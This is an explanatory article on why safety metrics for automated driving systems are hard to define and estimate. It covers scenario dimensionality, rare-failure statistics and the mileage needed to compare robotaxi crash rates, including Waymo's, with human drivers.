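# Dimensionality problems in defining safety metrics for AI-based systems

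## What a safety metric for a driving system measures

A safety metric for an automated driving system is a number, or a small set of numbers, that measures how often the system fails across all the situations it may meet on the road. Engineers use such metrics to decide when a vehicle may drive without a human at the wheel, and regulators use them to judge that decision. The metric is hard to define because even a few seconds of motorway driving take many numbers to describe, and it is hard to estimate because serious failures are rare.

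In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the robotaxi fleets of China and the United States at 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and reports that manufacturers will have to supply evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. What should count as evidence is less settled. A record of the forum's March session at GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves much of the choice of metric to the manufacturer.

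### Driving systems and learned components

The usual scale of driving automation, listed in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Robotaxis are level 4 systems. While active, such a system does all the driving, from choosing manoeuvres such as lane changes to steering and braking from moment to moment. In a typical design, sensors deliver images and distances, a perception stage turns them into a list of objects, a prediction stage estimates where those objects will go, and a planning stage picks a path and a speed.

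Some links in this chain follow written rules. An engineer can state what a speed limiter should do for every possible input, and then check the code against that statement. A learned component is a part of the system, such as a perception network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) adopts a similar distinction from the standard ISO/PAS 8800, which describes an AI model as something that draws inferences without being completely defined by human knowledge.

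Nobody can write out the full requirements for a learned component, and pedestrian detection is the standard example. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which excludes somebody in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes the omission but also includes bus passengers. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows that a usable requirement must also specify which features make a pedestrian, at what distance the network must detect one, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. His own version requires correct detection of each pedestrian within the critical range, in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and a position error good enough to avoid collisions. Somebody must still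 set values for the range, N, the detection rate and the position error.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes complete requirements so that engineers can verify each refinement of the design against its specification. A training set can't replace such a specification because it contains a finite number of examples, while a specification can cover infinitely many inputs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concluded that the standard can require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify fully, but has to relax its demand for completeness for functions that need perception.

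A driving system still relies on assumptions when a neural network replaces its rules. According to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, the network's architecture and training data contain these assumptions, and the test data contain the assumptions about where the system may operate. No one can read them directly.

Machine learning accounts for only part of the difficulty. Nolte and colleagues describe a case in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars and the developers never specified that hidden areas can contain people. A perception system built entirely from hand-written rules would have the same omission. Developers cannot foresee every situation in an open-ended world, whichever way they build the system.

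### Describing the road in numbers

Developers narrow the problem by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard wording, which also includes time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a list of parameters with their permitted ranges and the set of relations between those parameters. For instance, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. The ranges are often easy to state, but the relations can be nearly impossible to write down beforehand, especially those involving weather.

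A scenario is a short stretch of driving, described by the road, the weather and what each road user does over time. A scenario parameter is one number or category in that description, and the dimension d is the count of parameters. A logical scenario specifies a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario specifies a value for each. The logical scenario is therefore a region in a space with d axes, and each concrete scenario is a point in that region.

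Take a car that cuts in on a motorway. The automated car drives in its lane, and another car moves over from the next lane into the space ahead. Six parameters give a serviceable description:

- the automated car's own speed
- the gap to the other car at the moment it enters the lane
- the relative speed of the two cars
- the other car's lateral speed
- the friction of the road surface
- the light

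Each parameter can be split into ten values. For a gap of up to 90 metres, as in a cut-in experiment in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024), each step is 9 metres wide. A second vehicle adds its own gap, speed and movements, and a fuller environment adds rain, glare, road curvature and worn lane markings. The description then has eighteen parameters, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

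The same manoeuvre can be described with very different numbers of parameters. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing* describes a cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the relative speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) includes a version with three, modelled on the UN regulation for automated lane keeping. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) proposes a longer list, with three numbers each for the start and the end of the lane change alone. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022) records the other car's speed and lateral position at 50 instants and adds three further parameters, for a total of 103. A short list is easier to test but omits detail, such as a driver hesitating halfway across the line, and the list alone doesn't show whether that detail matters for safety.

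### The failure rate

Let x be a concrete scenario, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise. The engineers define failure, usually as a crash.

The value of f can depend on several parameters at once, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose the other car enters 15 metres ahead and holds a speed 8 metres per second below that of the automated car. If the automated car starts to brake one second later, the gap has shrunk to 7 metres, and slowing by 8 metres per second before the gap closes takes a deceleration of 8²/(2 × 7), about 4.6 metres per second squared. A dry road allows nearly 8 and packed snow about 3, so f is 0 on the dry road and 1 on the snow. Braking within half a second would have avoided the crash even on snow, but in poor light the perception network may need longer than that to detect the other car.

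The operating distribution, P, gives the probability with which each scenario occurs in real use. The failure rate is the average of f over P:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each scenario the system may meet by one if the system fails in it and by zero if it does not, then adds up the results. The failure rate is thus the total probability of the scenarios in which the system fails. If chance events outside the scenario description, such as sensor noise, also affect the outcome, f(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1 and the formula stays the same. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate in this way and gives the simplest way to estimate it, which is to draw n scenarios at random from P, run them, and divide the number of crashes by n.

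Burton arrives at an equivalent formula by starting from the requirements. Ideally, the component would meet its guarantees on every input that satisfies the stated assumptions. No one can prove this for a realistic system, so he instead requires that the inputs on which the guarantees hold have a large enough total probability. The safety requirement becomes statistical because the specification is incomplete.

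A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the distribution of situations it meets. For example, a car might fail in one of every thousand cut-ins on snow and in no others. Its failure rate would be 1 in 100,000 cut-ins where 1% of cut-ins happen on snow, but 1 in 10,000 where 10% do. As Burton concedes, the distribution P is never fully known for something as complex as road traffic, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. Researchers can estimate parts of P from recordings. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) builds the joint distribution of gap and relative speed from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that some studies instead treat all parameter values as equally likely. The formula then gives the failure rate for that assumed distribution,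 not the rate at which the car will fail on the road.

The scope of P also needs care. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), work on failure rates typically covers one type of scenario rather than the whole operational design domain (ODD). To calculate an overall failure rate from the rates for individual scenario types, such as cut-ins, one has to multiply each type's failure rate by how often that type occurs and add up the products. The sum leaves out any type that nobody listed, however dangerous it is.

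An average also hides a system's failure modes, which are recognisable ways of failing, such as missing a pedestrian or braking without cause. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulation. It counted a run as a failure if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below 0.1 seconds. Openpilot failed in roughly 1 in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once every 1,250 miles. The failures fell into several distinct clusters. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera and the perception network correctly gave a very uncertain estimate of where the car ahead was, but the planning stage accelerated into it anyway. An engineer can fix this fault, but needs more information than the failure rate to do so. The testing method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of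 Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) takes the crash rate as its most basic result and adds the types of crash, their severity, and a search for unanticipated failure modes.

### Outcomes, coverage and component scores

Crashes per mile is an outcome metric. It estimates the failure rate itself, measured per mile rather than per scenario, and it is what the public and regulators ultimately care about.

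Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that testing has reached at least once. It depends on neither P nor f. A system that crashed in every test would have the same coverage as one that crashed in none, and a combination that occurs daily counts no more than one that occurs once a decade. The width of the steps also matters, because a single step can contain both crashes and safe outcomes. On a dry road, with a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a one-second delay, a 9-metre gap ends in a crash and an 18-metre gap does not, yet both lie at the edges of the same 9-metre step, which one test is enough to cover.

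Component metrics score one part of the system, for instance by the share of pedestrians that the perception network misses. They are easy to compute on recorded images but only loosely related to crashes. Suppose two networks each miss a pedestrian in 50 of 5,000 images. The first network's misses are scattered, so a later stage can fill them in from neighbouring images. The second network misses the pedestrian in 50 consecutive images, which at 25 images a second means two seconds without a detection, or 60 metres of road at motorway speed. Burton notes more generally that consecutive errors may be harder to catch than sporadic ones, and he doubts that the usual benchmark scores, which ignore this difference, are very informative about safety. There is also no agreed way to translate between the levels. Nolte and colleagues note that the ISO/PAS 8800 process starts from system-level safety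 requirements that it takes as given, and that good system-level metrics are still a research topic.

### Five answers

Researchers and companies have proposed five ways to get a trustworthy metric out of a space too large to test exhaustively.

1. Count crashes on the road, over enough miles to compare the system's crash rate with that of human drivers.
2. Cover the operating conditions, by dividing the ODD into scenarios and testing until every relevant condition, or every combination of a few conditions, has had its turn.
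3. Sample dangerous cases more often than they occur, and weight the results to correct for it, a technique that statisticians call importance sampling.
4. Prove mathematically that the system cannot fail in one part of the space, and put an upper bound on the probability of failure in the rest.
5. Argue from many partial measures, none of them sufficient alone, that the system as a whole is acceptably safe.

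## Why many dimensions and rare failures make the metric hard

The failure rate depends on the outcome f(x) of each scenario and its probability P(x), and engineers can't fully determine either. There are too many scenarios to run, and those already run lie far from most of the others. Traffic recordings cover only parts of P, and people can reasonably disagree about what f should count. The number of dimensions explains much of this difficulty, but it doesn't affect the simplest way of estimating a failure rate, where the number of scenarios needed depends on how rare failures are.

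### Too many scenarios to run

Six cut-in parameters with ten values each give 10⁶ combinations, or cells. A computer that runs a million simulations a second, which is a generous assumption, would finish them in one second. The eighteen-parameter description has 10¹⁸ cells, and the same computer would need 10¹² seconds, or about 31,700 years. A computer a thousand times faster would still take 32 years, and three more parameters would cancel the improvement.

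The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s. He was working on dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by computing the best choice in every state a system can reach. Each variable added to the description of a state multiplies the number of states.

One might hope to skip most cells because neighbouring scenarios tend to end alike. To see how much this helps, replace the yes-or-no outcome f with a graded one, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, which *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses to measure how close a simulated car came to crashing. Suppose this quantity is Lipschitz, meaning that it can't change faster than some fixed rate as the parameters change. A test then gives approximate information about everything nearby, and a fine enough grid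 of tests pins the quantity down everywhere to within an error ε. Liu and Feng (2022), in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the price:

$$\text{number of tests} \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

If each parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, eighteen parameters again require about 10¹⁸ tests. Halving the allowed error multiplies that number by 2¹⁸, or roughly 262,000.

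The bound describes the worst case, in which engineers know only that the quantity is Lipschitz. If most parameters have little influence, far fewer tests are enough. But the bound can also be too optimistic. The crash indicator f is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between a near miss and a crash. A learned component can introduce more jumps, for instance when a slight change in lighting makes a network stop detecting a pedestrian. Burton lists robustness to such small changes among the guarantees that engineers may have to require of a network, so they can't assume it when they plan the tests.

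### Tested scenarios are far apart

Suppose the engineers give up on a full grid and run as many scenarios as they can. They would like to judge an untested scenario by similar ones they have tested, but in many dimensions there are hardly any similar ones. *Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of lecture notes by Koski, explains that this happens because volume grows so fast with the number of dimensions that the available data become sparse.

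With d parameters, each again running from 0 to 1, a cube that holds 1% of the volume of the scenario space has sides of length 0.01^(1/d). Each side covers 10% of its axis when there are two parameters, but 77% when there are eighteen, which is about 70 metres on a gap axis of 90 metres. The earlier dry-road example had a crash at a gap of 9 metres and a safe outcome at 18, so we can infer little about any one scenario from a group whose gaps differ by up to 70 metres. The group also spans most of the range of speed, friction and light.

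More testing barely helps. If engineers scatter a million tests evenly over eighteen dimensions, a cube that contains one test on average still spans 46% of each parameter's range, which is 42 metres for the gap. Adding parameters also makes the nearest test much less distinct from a typical one. With two parameters, the nearest of a million random tests is about a thousandth as far away as a typical one, but with eighteen it is about a third as far.

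These figures assume that scenarios fill the space evenly, but real ones do not. In the 103-parameter description of a lane change, for example, the car's position at one instant nearly fixes its position at the next, so the recordings vary in far fewer than 103 independent ways. However, uneven data also make rare scenarios hard to collect. According to *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, each additional hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenarios, while debris, washed-out lane markings and cars on the wrong side of the road remain scarce.

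### Estimating the operating distribution

A car on a public road meets scenarios with their true probabilities, even if nobody knows them. A simulator has to draw scenarios from a distribution P that an engineer supplies, and estimating P also takes more data as d grows.

The 414,770 recorded cut-ins mentioned earlier cover two parameters well, gap and relative speed. Dividing each parameter into ten steps gives 100 cells, with more than 4,000 recordings per cell on average. With six parameters, there would be fewer recordings than cells. With eighteen, the recordings could fall in at most one of every 2.4 trillion cells.

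Smoothing, which spreads each recording over its surroundings, can work better than counting recordings in cells, but it also needs more data as the number of parameters grows. For a kernel density estimate, the most common kind of smoothing, the average squared error typically falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) if the true distribution is smooth, where n is the number of recordings and d is the number of parameters. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as much data with two parameters, 316 times with six and 316,000 times with eighteen.

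If the parameters were independent, engineers could avoid this problem by estimating eighteen separate distributions and multiplying them. But driving conditions are often linked. For example, heavy rain might fall 2% of the time and the road might be slippery 2% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.04% of driving, but if rain makes the road slippery, they coincide in nearly 2%, about fifty times as often. *Dash2Sim* notes that rare objects, road layouts, behaviours and weather often occur together, so assuming independence is least reliable for the scenarios that matter most to safety.

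Road users also influence one another, which adds dimensions. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* starts with the example of a roundabout where one vehicle is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulated distances between them don't follow the real distribution, the simulator can underestimate how often such vehicles crash. Real traffic involves many drivers who keep reacting to each other, so the distribution covers the joint movements of all of them over a long period.

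Because some of those movements depend on the automated car itself, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) writes the distribution as P(x; φ, π), where φ is the dynamics of the system and π those of its environment. A software update can therefore change P as well as f. The paper treats the weather and the general habits of surrounding drivers as nearly independent of the system, so engineers can estimate these from recordings. For variables that respond strongly to the system, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures, it suggests assuming a reasonable worst case, limited by law and domain knowledge.

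### Several kinds of failure, one number

Even if engineers knew f(x) and P(x) for every scenario, they would still have to decide what counts as a failure and how much each kind matters. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian, brake hard for a shadow or drift out of its lane, and a single metric has to combine these.

Reliability engineers, who deal with the same question for bridges and aircraft, have simple rules for it. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, divide each measured quantity g_k by its permitted limit a_k. If breaking any one limit counts as failure, the largest ratio decides:

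$$\max_k \frac{g_k}{a_k} > 1$$

Suppose a car strays 0.5 metres from its path during a run, where the limit is 0.4, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, where the limit is 8. The ratios to the limits are 1.25 and 0.75, and the run is a failure because the largest ratio is above 1. If a system fails only when it breaks all its limits at once, the run is a failure only when the smallest ratio is above 1. That rule suits systems with backups, such as a camera and a radar that would both have to miss the same pedestrian.

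Both rules give a yes-or-no result and ignore how severe the failure was. Severity can be included by multiplying the frequency of each kind of failure by a severity weight and adding up the products, but the choice of weights can decide which system looks safer. In a hypothetical example, system A has 200 minor collisions and one fatal crash in ten million miles, while system B has 50 minor collisions and two fatal crashes over the same distance. If a fatal crash weighs as much as 100 minor collisions, A scores 300 and B scores 250, so B looks safer. If it weighs as much as 1,000, A scores 1,200 and B scores 2,050, so A looks safer. The order changes at a weight of 150, and testing cannot determine whether the right weight is above or below that.

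A combined score also discards information that engineers need in order to act. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) criticizes the use of such scores in the forecasts a vehicle uses while driving, because two possible futures with the same product of probability and severity may threaten different safety requirements or leave different amounts of room for recovery, and so require different responses. Likewise, two equal scores in a fleet's safety record may reflect problems that need quite different repairs.

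The alternative is to list the failure modes and set a limit for each. This makes the choices visible but doesn't remove them, because the limits can conflict. If a network reports pedestrians on weaker evidence, it misses fewer people but makes the vehicle brake for shadows more often. Burton therefore treats safety assurance as an optimisation problem in which a model may have to satisfy several conflicting acceptance criteria.

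A list of failure modes can still hide a dangerous group of scenarios. Suppose a car misses pedestrians in one encounter in a million overall, and half of the misses involve wheelchair users at dusk, who make up only 0.1% of encounters. Their risk of being missed is one in 2,000, which is 500 times the average. Burton mentions one safeguard, which is to require that errors be spread equally across classes of input. But somebody has to define those classes, and they may not think of every class that matters.

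### What the number of dimensions does not affect

Suppose now that engineers have settled on a definition of failure and can draw n independent scenarios from P. Beck and Zuev show that if the true failure rate is p, the share of failures among these runs is correct on average and has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error r is the standard deviation divided by p:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n\,p}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

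Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires n = 10⁸ runs. These runs produce 100 failures on average, and the number of failures determines the accuracy.

The formula does not contain the dimension d. Each run adds a one or a zero to the average, however many parameters describe the scenario. Similarly, a random sample of a thousand voters is equally informative in an opinion poll whether the voters differ in three respects or three hundred. The shape of the failure region doesn't affect the accuracy either. Beck and Zuev point out that the region could be as ragged as a fractal.

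| Parameters | Cells of ten values each | Side of a cube holding 1% of the volume | Recorded cut-ins per cell, on average | Random runs for p = 10⁻⁶, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 4,148 | 10⁸ |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 46% | 0.41 | 10⁸ |
| 18 | 10¹⁸ | 77% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁸ |

Relative error is the right measure here because absolute error can make a useless estimate look accurate. If the true failure rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing* uses relative accuracy for the same reason. Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. In the example given by *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to within a relative error of 1% takes 10⁷ samples.

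A relative error of 10% still leaves about one estimate in three further than 10% from the truth. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore adds an explicit chance δ of missing the target:

$$n \ge \frac{1-p}{p\,\delta\,r^2}$$

With p at one in a million, r at 10% and δ at 5%, the formula gives two billion runs. It uses an inequality that holds for any distribution, so it can overstate the number needed. With this many runs, the estimates closely follow a bell curve, so about 380 million runs are enough.

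The safer a system is, the more testing it takes to measure how safe it is. He and colleagues quote safety thresholds of 10⁻⁴ failures per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. Measuring failure rates at those levels with a relative error of 10% would take a million handled items for the robots and 100 billion flight hours for the aircraft.

For driving, the answer depends heavily on the event. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million ten-second runs to within 10% takes a hundred million runs, or about 32 years of simulated driving, which a hundred computers working in real time could finish in four months. Fatal crashes are far rarer. The preprint by Liu and Feng gives a rate of about one fatality per 10⁸ miles for human drivers. If a ten-second run covers an eighth of a mile, as in the Openpilot tests, estimating that rate to within 10% takes 8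 × 10¹⁰ runs, or 25,000 years of simulated driving. This is close to the figure that made the full grid impossible, and it results from rarity alone.

In simulation, random sampling needs an accurate P, which takes more data the more parameters there are. It also gives only one number for the whole of P. An engineer who already suspects that wheelchair users at dusk are at risk can estimate the failure rate for that group with about 2 × 10⁸ random encounters. Without that suspicion, the engineer must search for the dangerous combination of parameters, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with d.

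The lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) list searching for failures and estimating their probability as separate goals of safety validation. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes the usual methods for both. Search methods often scale poorly when several road users each follow their own trajectory, so engineers rely on a few hand-picked variables. Methods for estimating the probability of rare events commonly assume simplified traffic models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

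### The curse of rarity

Rare failures make a driving system harder to train as well as harder to measure. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that safety-critical events in a high-dimensional space are so rare that most available data contain very little information about them. They argue that the problem depends on dangerous events being rare and the environment being complex, not on whether the distribution has the "long tail" of unusual situations that engineers often describe.

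Methods for training on unbalanced data, in which some kinds of object appear far more often than others, usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1. According to Liu and Feng, the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. They add that a dangerous failure may consist of several misclassifications in a row, which is rarer than any one of them. As cars become safer, they also produce fewer of the events needed for further training, which makes the shortage worse.

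Their theorem concerns the way neural networks learn. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that improves the average score on the data. That direction is the gradient. Let Y be the gradient that one piece of data X gives for one parameter of the network, and let m be the average of Y over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute m exactly, so each training step estimates it from a batch of n pieces of data. Liu and Feng compare two estimates:

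$$\tilde m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(X_i)$$

The all-data estimate m̃ is the ordinary average of the gradients over all n data points. The critical-only estimate m̂ also divides by n, but it replaces the gradients of all data outside the safety-critical set B with zero. The theorem assumes that gradients from normal data cancel out on average, so both estimates have the correct mean. However, m̃ is noisier because the normal gradients don't cancel exactly in any one batch, and the remainder can obscure the few critical gradients.

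To say how much noisier the ordinary average is, the theorem needs an independence assumption. Let ρ be the share of critical data. The assumption is that squared gradients are, on average, as large for critical data as for all data, or E[Y²𝟙_B] = ρE[Y²]. The proof then takes one line:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mathbb{1}_B) = \rho\,E[Y^2] - m^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\big(E[Y^2] - m^2\big) = \rho\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

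The inequality holds because ρ is at most 1. Dividing by n and rearranging gives the result:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde m) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat m)$$

If one piece of data in a million is critical, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of an estimate from the critical data alone. Liu and Feng write this factor as a power of ten, call the exponent (here 6) the rarity, and conclude that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. The factor is exponential only in that exponent and is inversely proportional to ρ, the fraction of data that is critical.

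That conclusion carries a proviso, which Liu and Feng state: the variance of the critical-only estimate must not itself shrink as critical data become rarer. They expect it not to change much. Yet their independence assumption makes it at most ρE[Y²]/n, which does shrink with ρ unless the gradients grow. The noise in the all-data estimate need not increase, then. What happens under these assumptions is that the signal fades, since m can be no larger than ρ times the typical size of a gradient. The two conditions of the theorem imply the following minimum numbers of samples for a relative error r, although Liu and Feng do not derive them:

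$$\text{all data: } \frac{1/\rho^2 - 1}{r^2} \qquad\qquad \text{critical data only: } \frac{1/\rho - 1}{r^2}$$

When ρ is one in a million and r is 10%, the all-data estimate needs at least 10¹⁴ samples. The critical-only estimate needs at least 10⁸, the same as the number of random runs needed to measure a failure rate of one in a million. That count includes normal samples, which make up more than 99.99% of those drawn. Discarding them reduces the noise, but engineers still have to collect or simulate them first.

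How far the theorem applies depends on the independence assumption. Liu and Feng defend it for the start of training, when a network's parameters are random and its gradients have little to do with whether a scene is dangerous. Later, once the network handles normal driving well, the gradients from normal data may become small, which would narrow the gap between the estimates. The gap would close if normal data contributed exactly nothing, as happens when one measures a failure rate, because every safe run adds a zero to the count. The theorem's factor of 1/ρ therefore describes a difficulty of learning, while the formula for random sampling already accounts for the difficulty of measuring.

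Selecting the critical data is also hard. According to the preprint, crashes alone are not enough, because the network must also learn from near misses. Not every moment before a crash belongs in the set either, because the situation may have been normal until another driver made a dangerous move. In the published version, the definition of critical data depends on the task.

### How the two curses interact

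The preprint treats dimensionality and rarity as separate curses and claims that each blocks the remedy for the other. The usual remedy for rarity is importance sampling, but its weights can vary enormously when there are many dimensions. According to the preprint, this is why most tests that use importance sampling involve short stretches of driving with few other road users. Deep learning has made many high-dimensional problems tractable, including the game of Go, for which the preprint quotes 10³⁶⁰ possible states. But deep learning needs informative data, and when failures are rare, almost all the data come from uneventful driving.

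In the published version, Liu and Feng include high dimension in the definition of the curse of rarity and describe a "compounding effect", but drop the explicit claim that the two problems obstruct each other. The milder wording fits the evidence better. Their theorem concerns only rarity, since it holds for each network parameter separately and does not involve the number of scenario parameters. Their claim about simulating rare events rests on earlier studies they cite and concerns particular techniques. Plain random sampling avoids the effect of dimension, but it needs a very large number of samples when failures are rare. To reduce that number, engineers need some idea of where the failures lie, which means searching through all the dimensions.

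He et al. sort problems by complexity and rarity. Go is complex, but the events that matter are not rare, since every game ends in a result that a program can learn from. Offshore platforms rarely fail, but He et al. consider them simple enough for engineers to estimate the risk analytically. They class the safety of automated vehicles as both complex and rare, because the environment is too complex to calculate and failures are too rare to provide much data.

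## First view: count crashes on the road

Real driving samples the operating distribution directly, so nobody has to list the parameters or model how other drivers react. Crashes in scenarios that no engineer thought of still count toward the total. Because the outcomes are real, there is also no simulation gap, meaning a difference between how the system or the traffic behaves in simulation and on the road. As with any random sample, the number of parameters doesn't affect the precision of the count, but getting a precise count takes many miles of driving.

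### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a failure. If the probability of failure were p in every mile, independently of the other miles, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the fleet has to drive until that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

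The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to traffic deaths. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

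That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% better than human drivers:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
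| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. If H is the human rate and A the improvement as a fraction, it comes from

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2 H}\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2$$

where 1.645 sets the 95% confidence and 0.842 the 80% chance of success. RAND's often-quoted figure of 5 billion miles leaves out the 0.842, so a fleet that really was 20% better would have only an even chance of showing it. Because A is squared, small improvements are very expensive to prove. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

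*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such figures rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most for large improvements in safety. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the bell-curve formula gives 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to demonstrate its safety. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

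Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made this argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the report cites neither pair. Since 2016, however, a fleet has driven the miles.

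### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
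| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals here come from an exact Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, with the human benchmark held fixed. For three serious crashes, the lowest and highest long-run averages that could plausibly produce that count are 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

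A wrong human benchmark could still distort the comparison. The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then reweights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. This adjustment can be large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, describes how an early robotaxi service in San Francisco operated in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the benchmark for the areas it served was more than 30% above that average.

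Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police and raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

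Even the choice between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles can reverse a result. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make its vehicles look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

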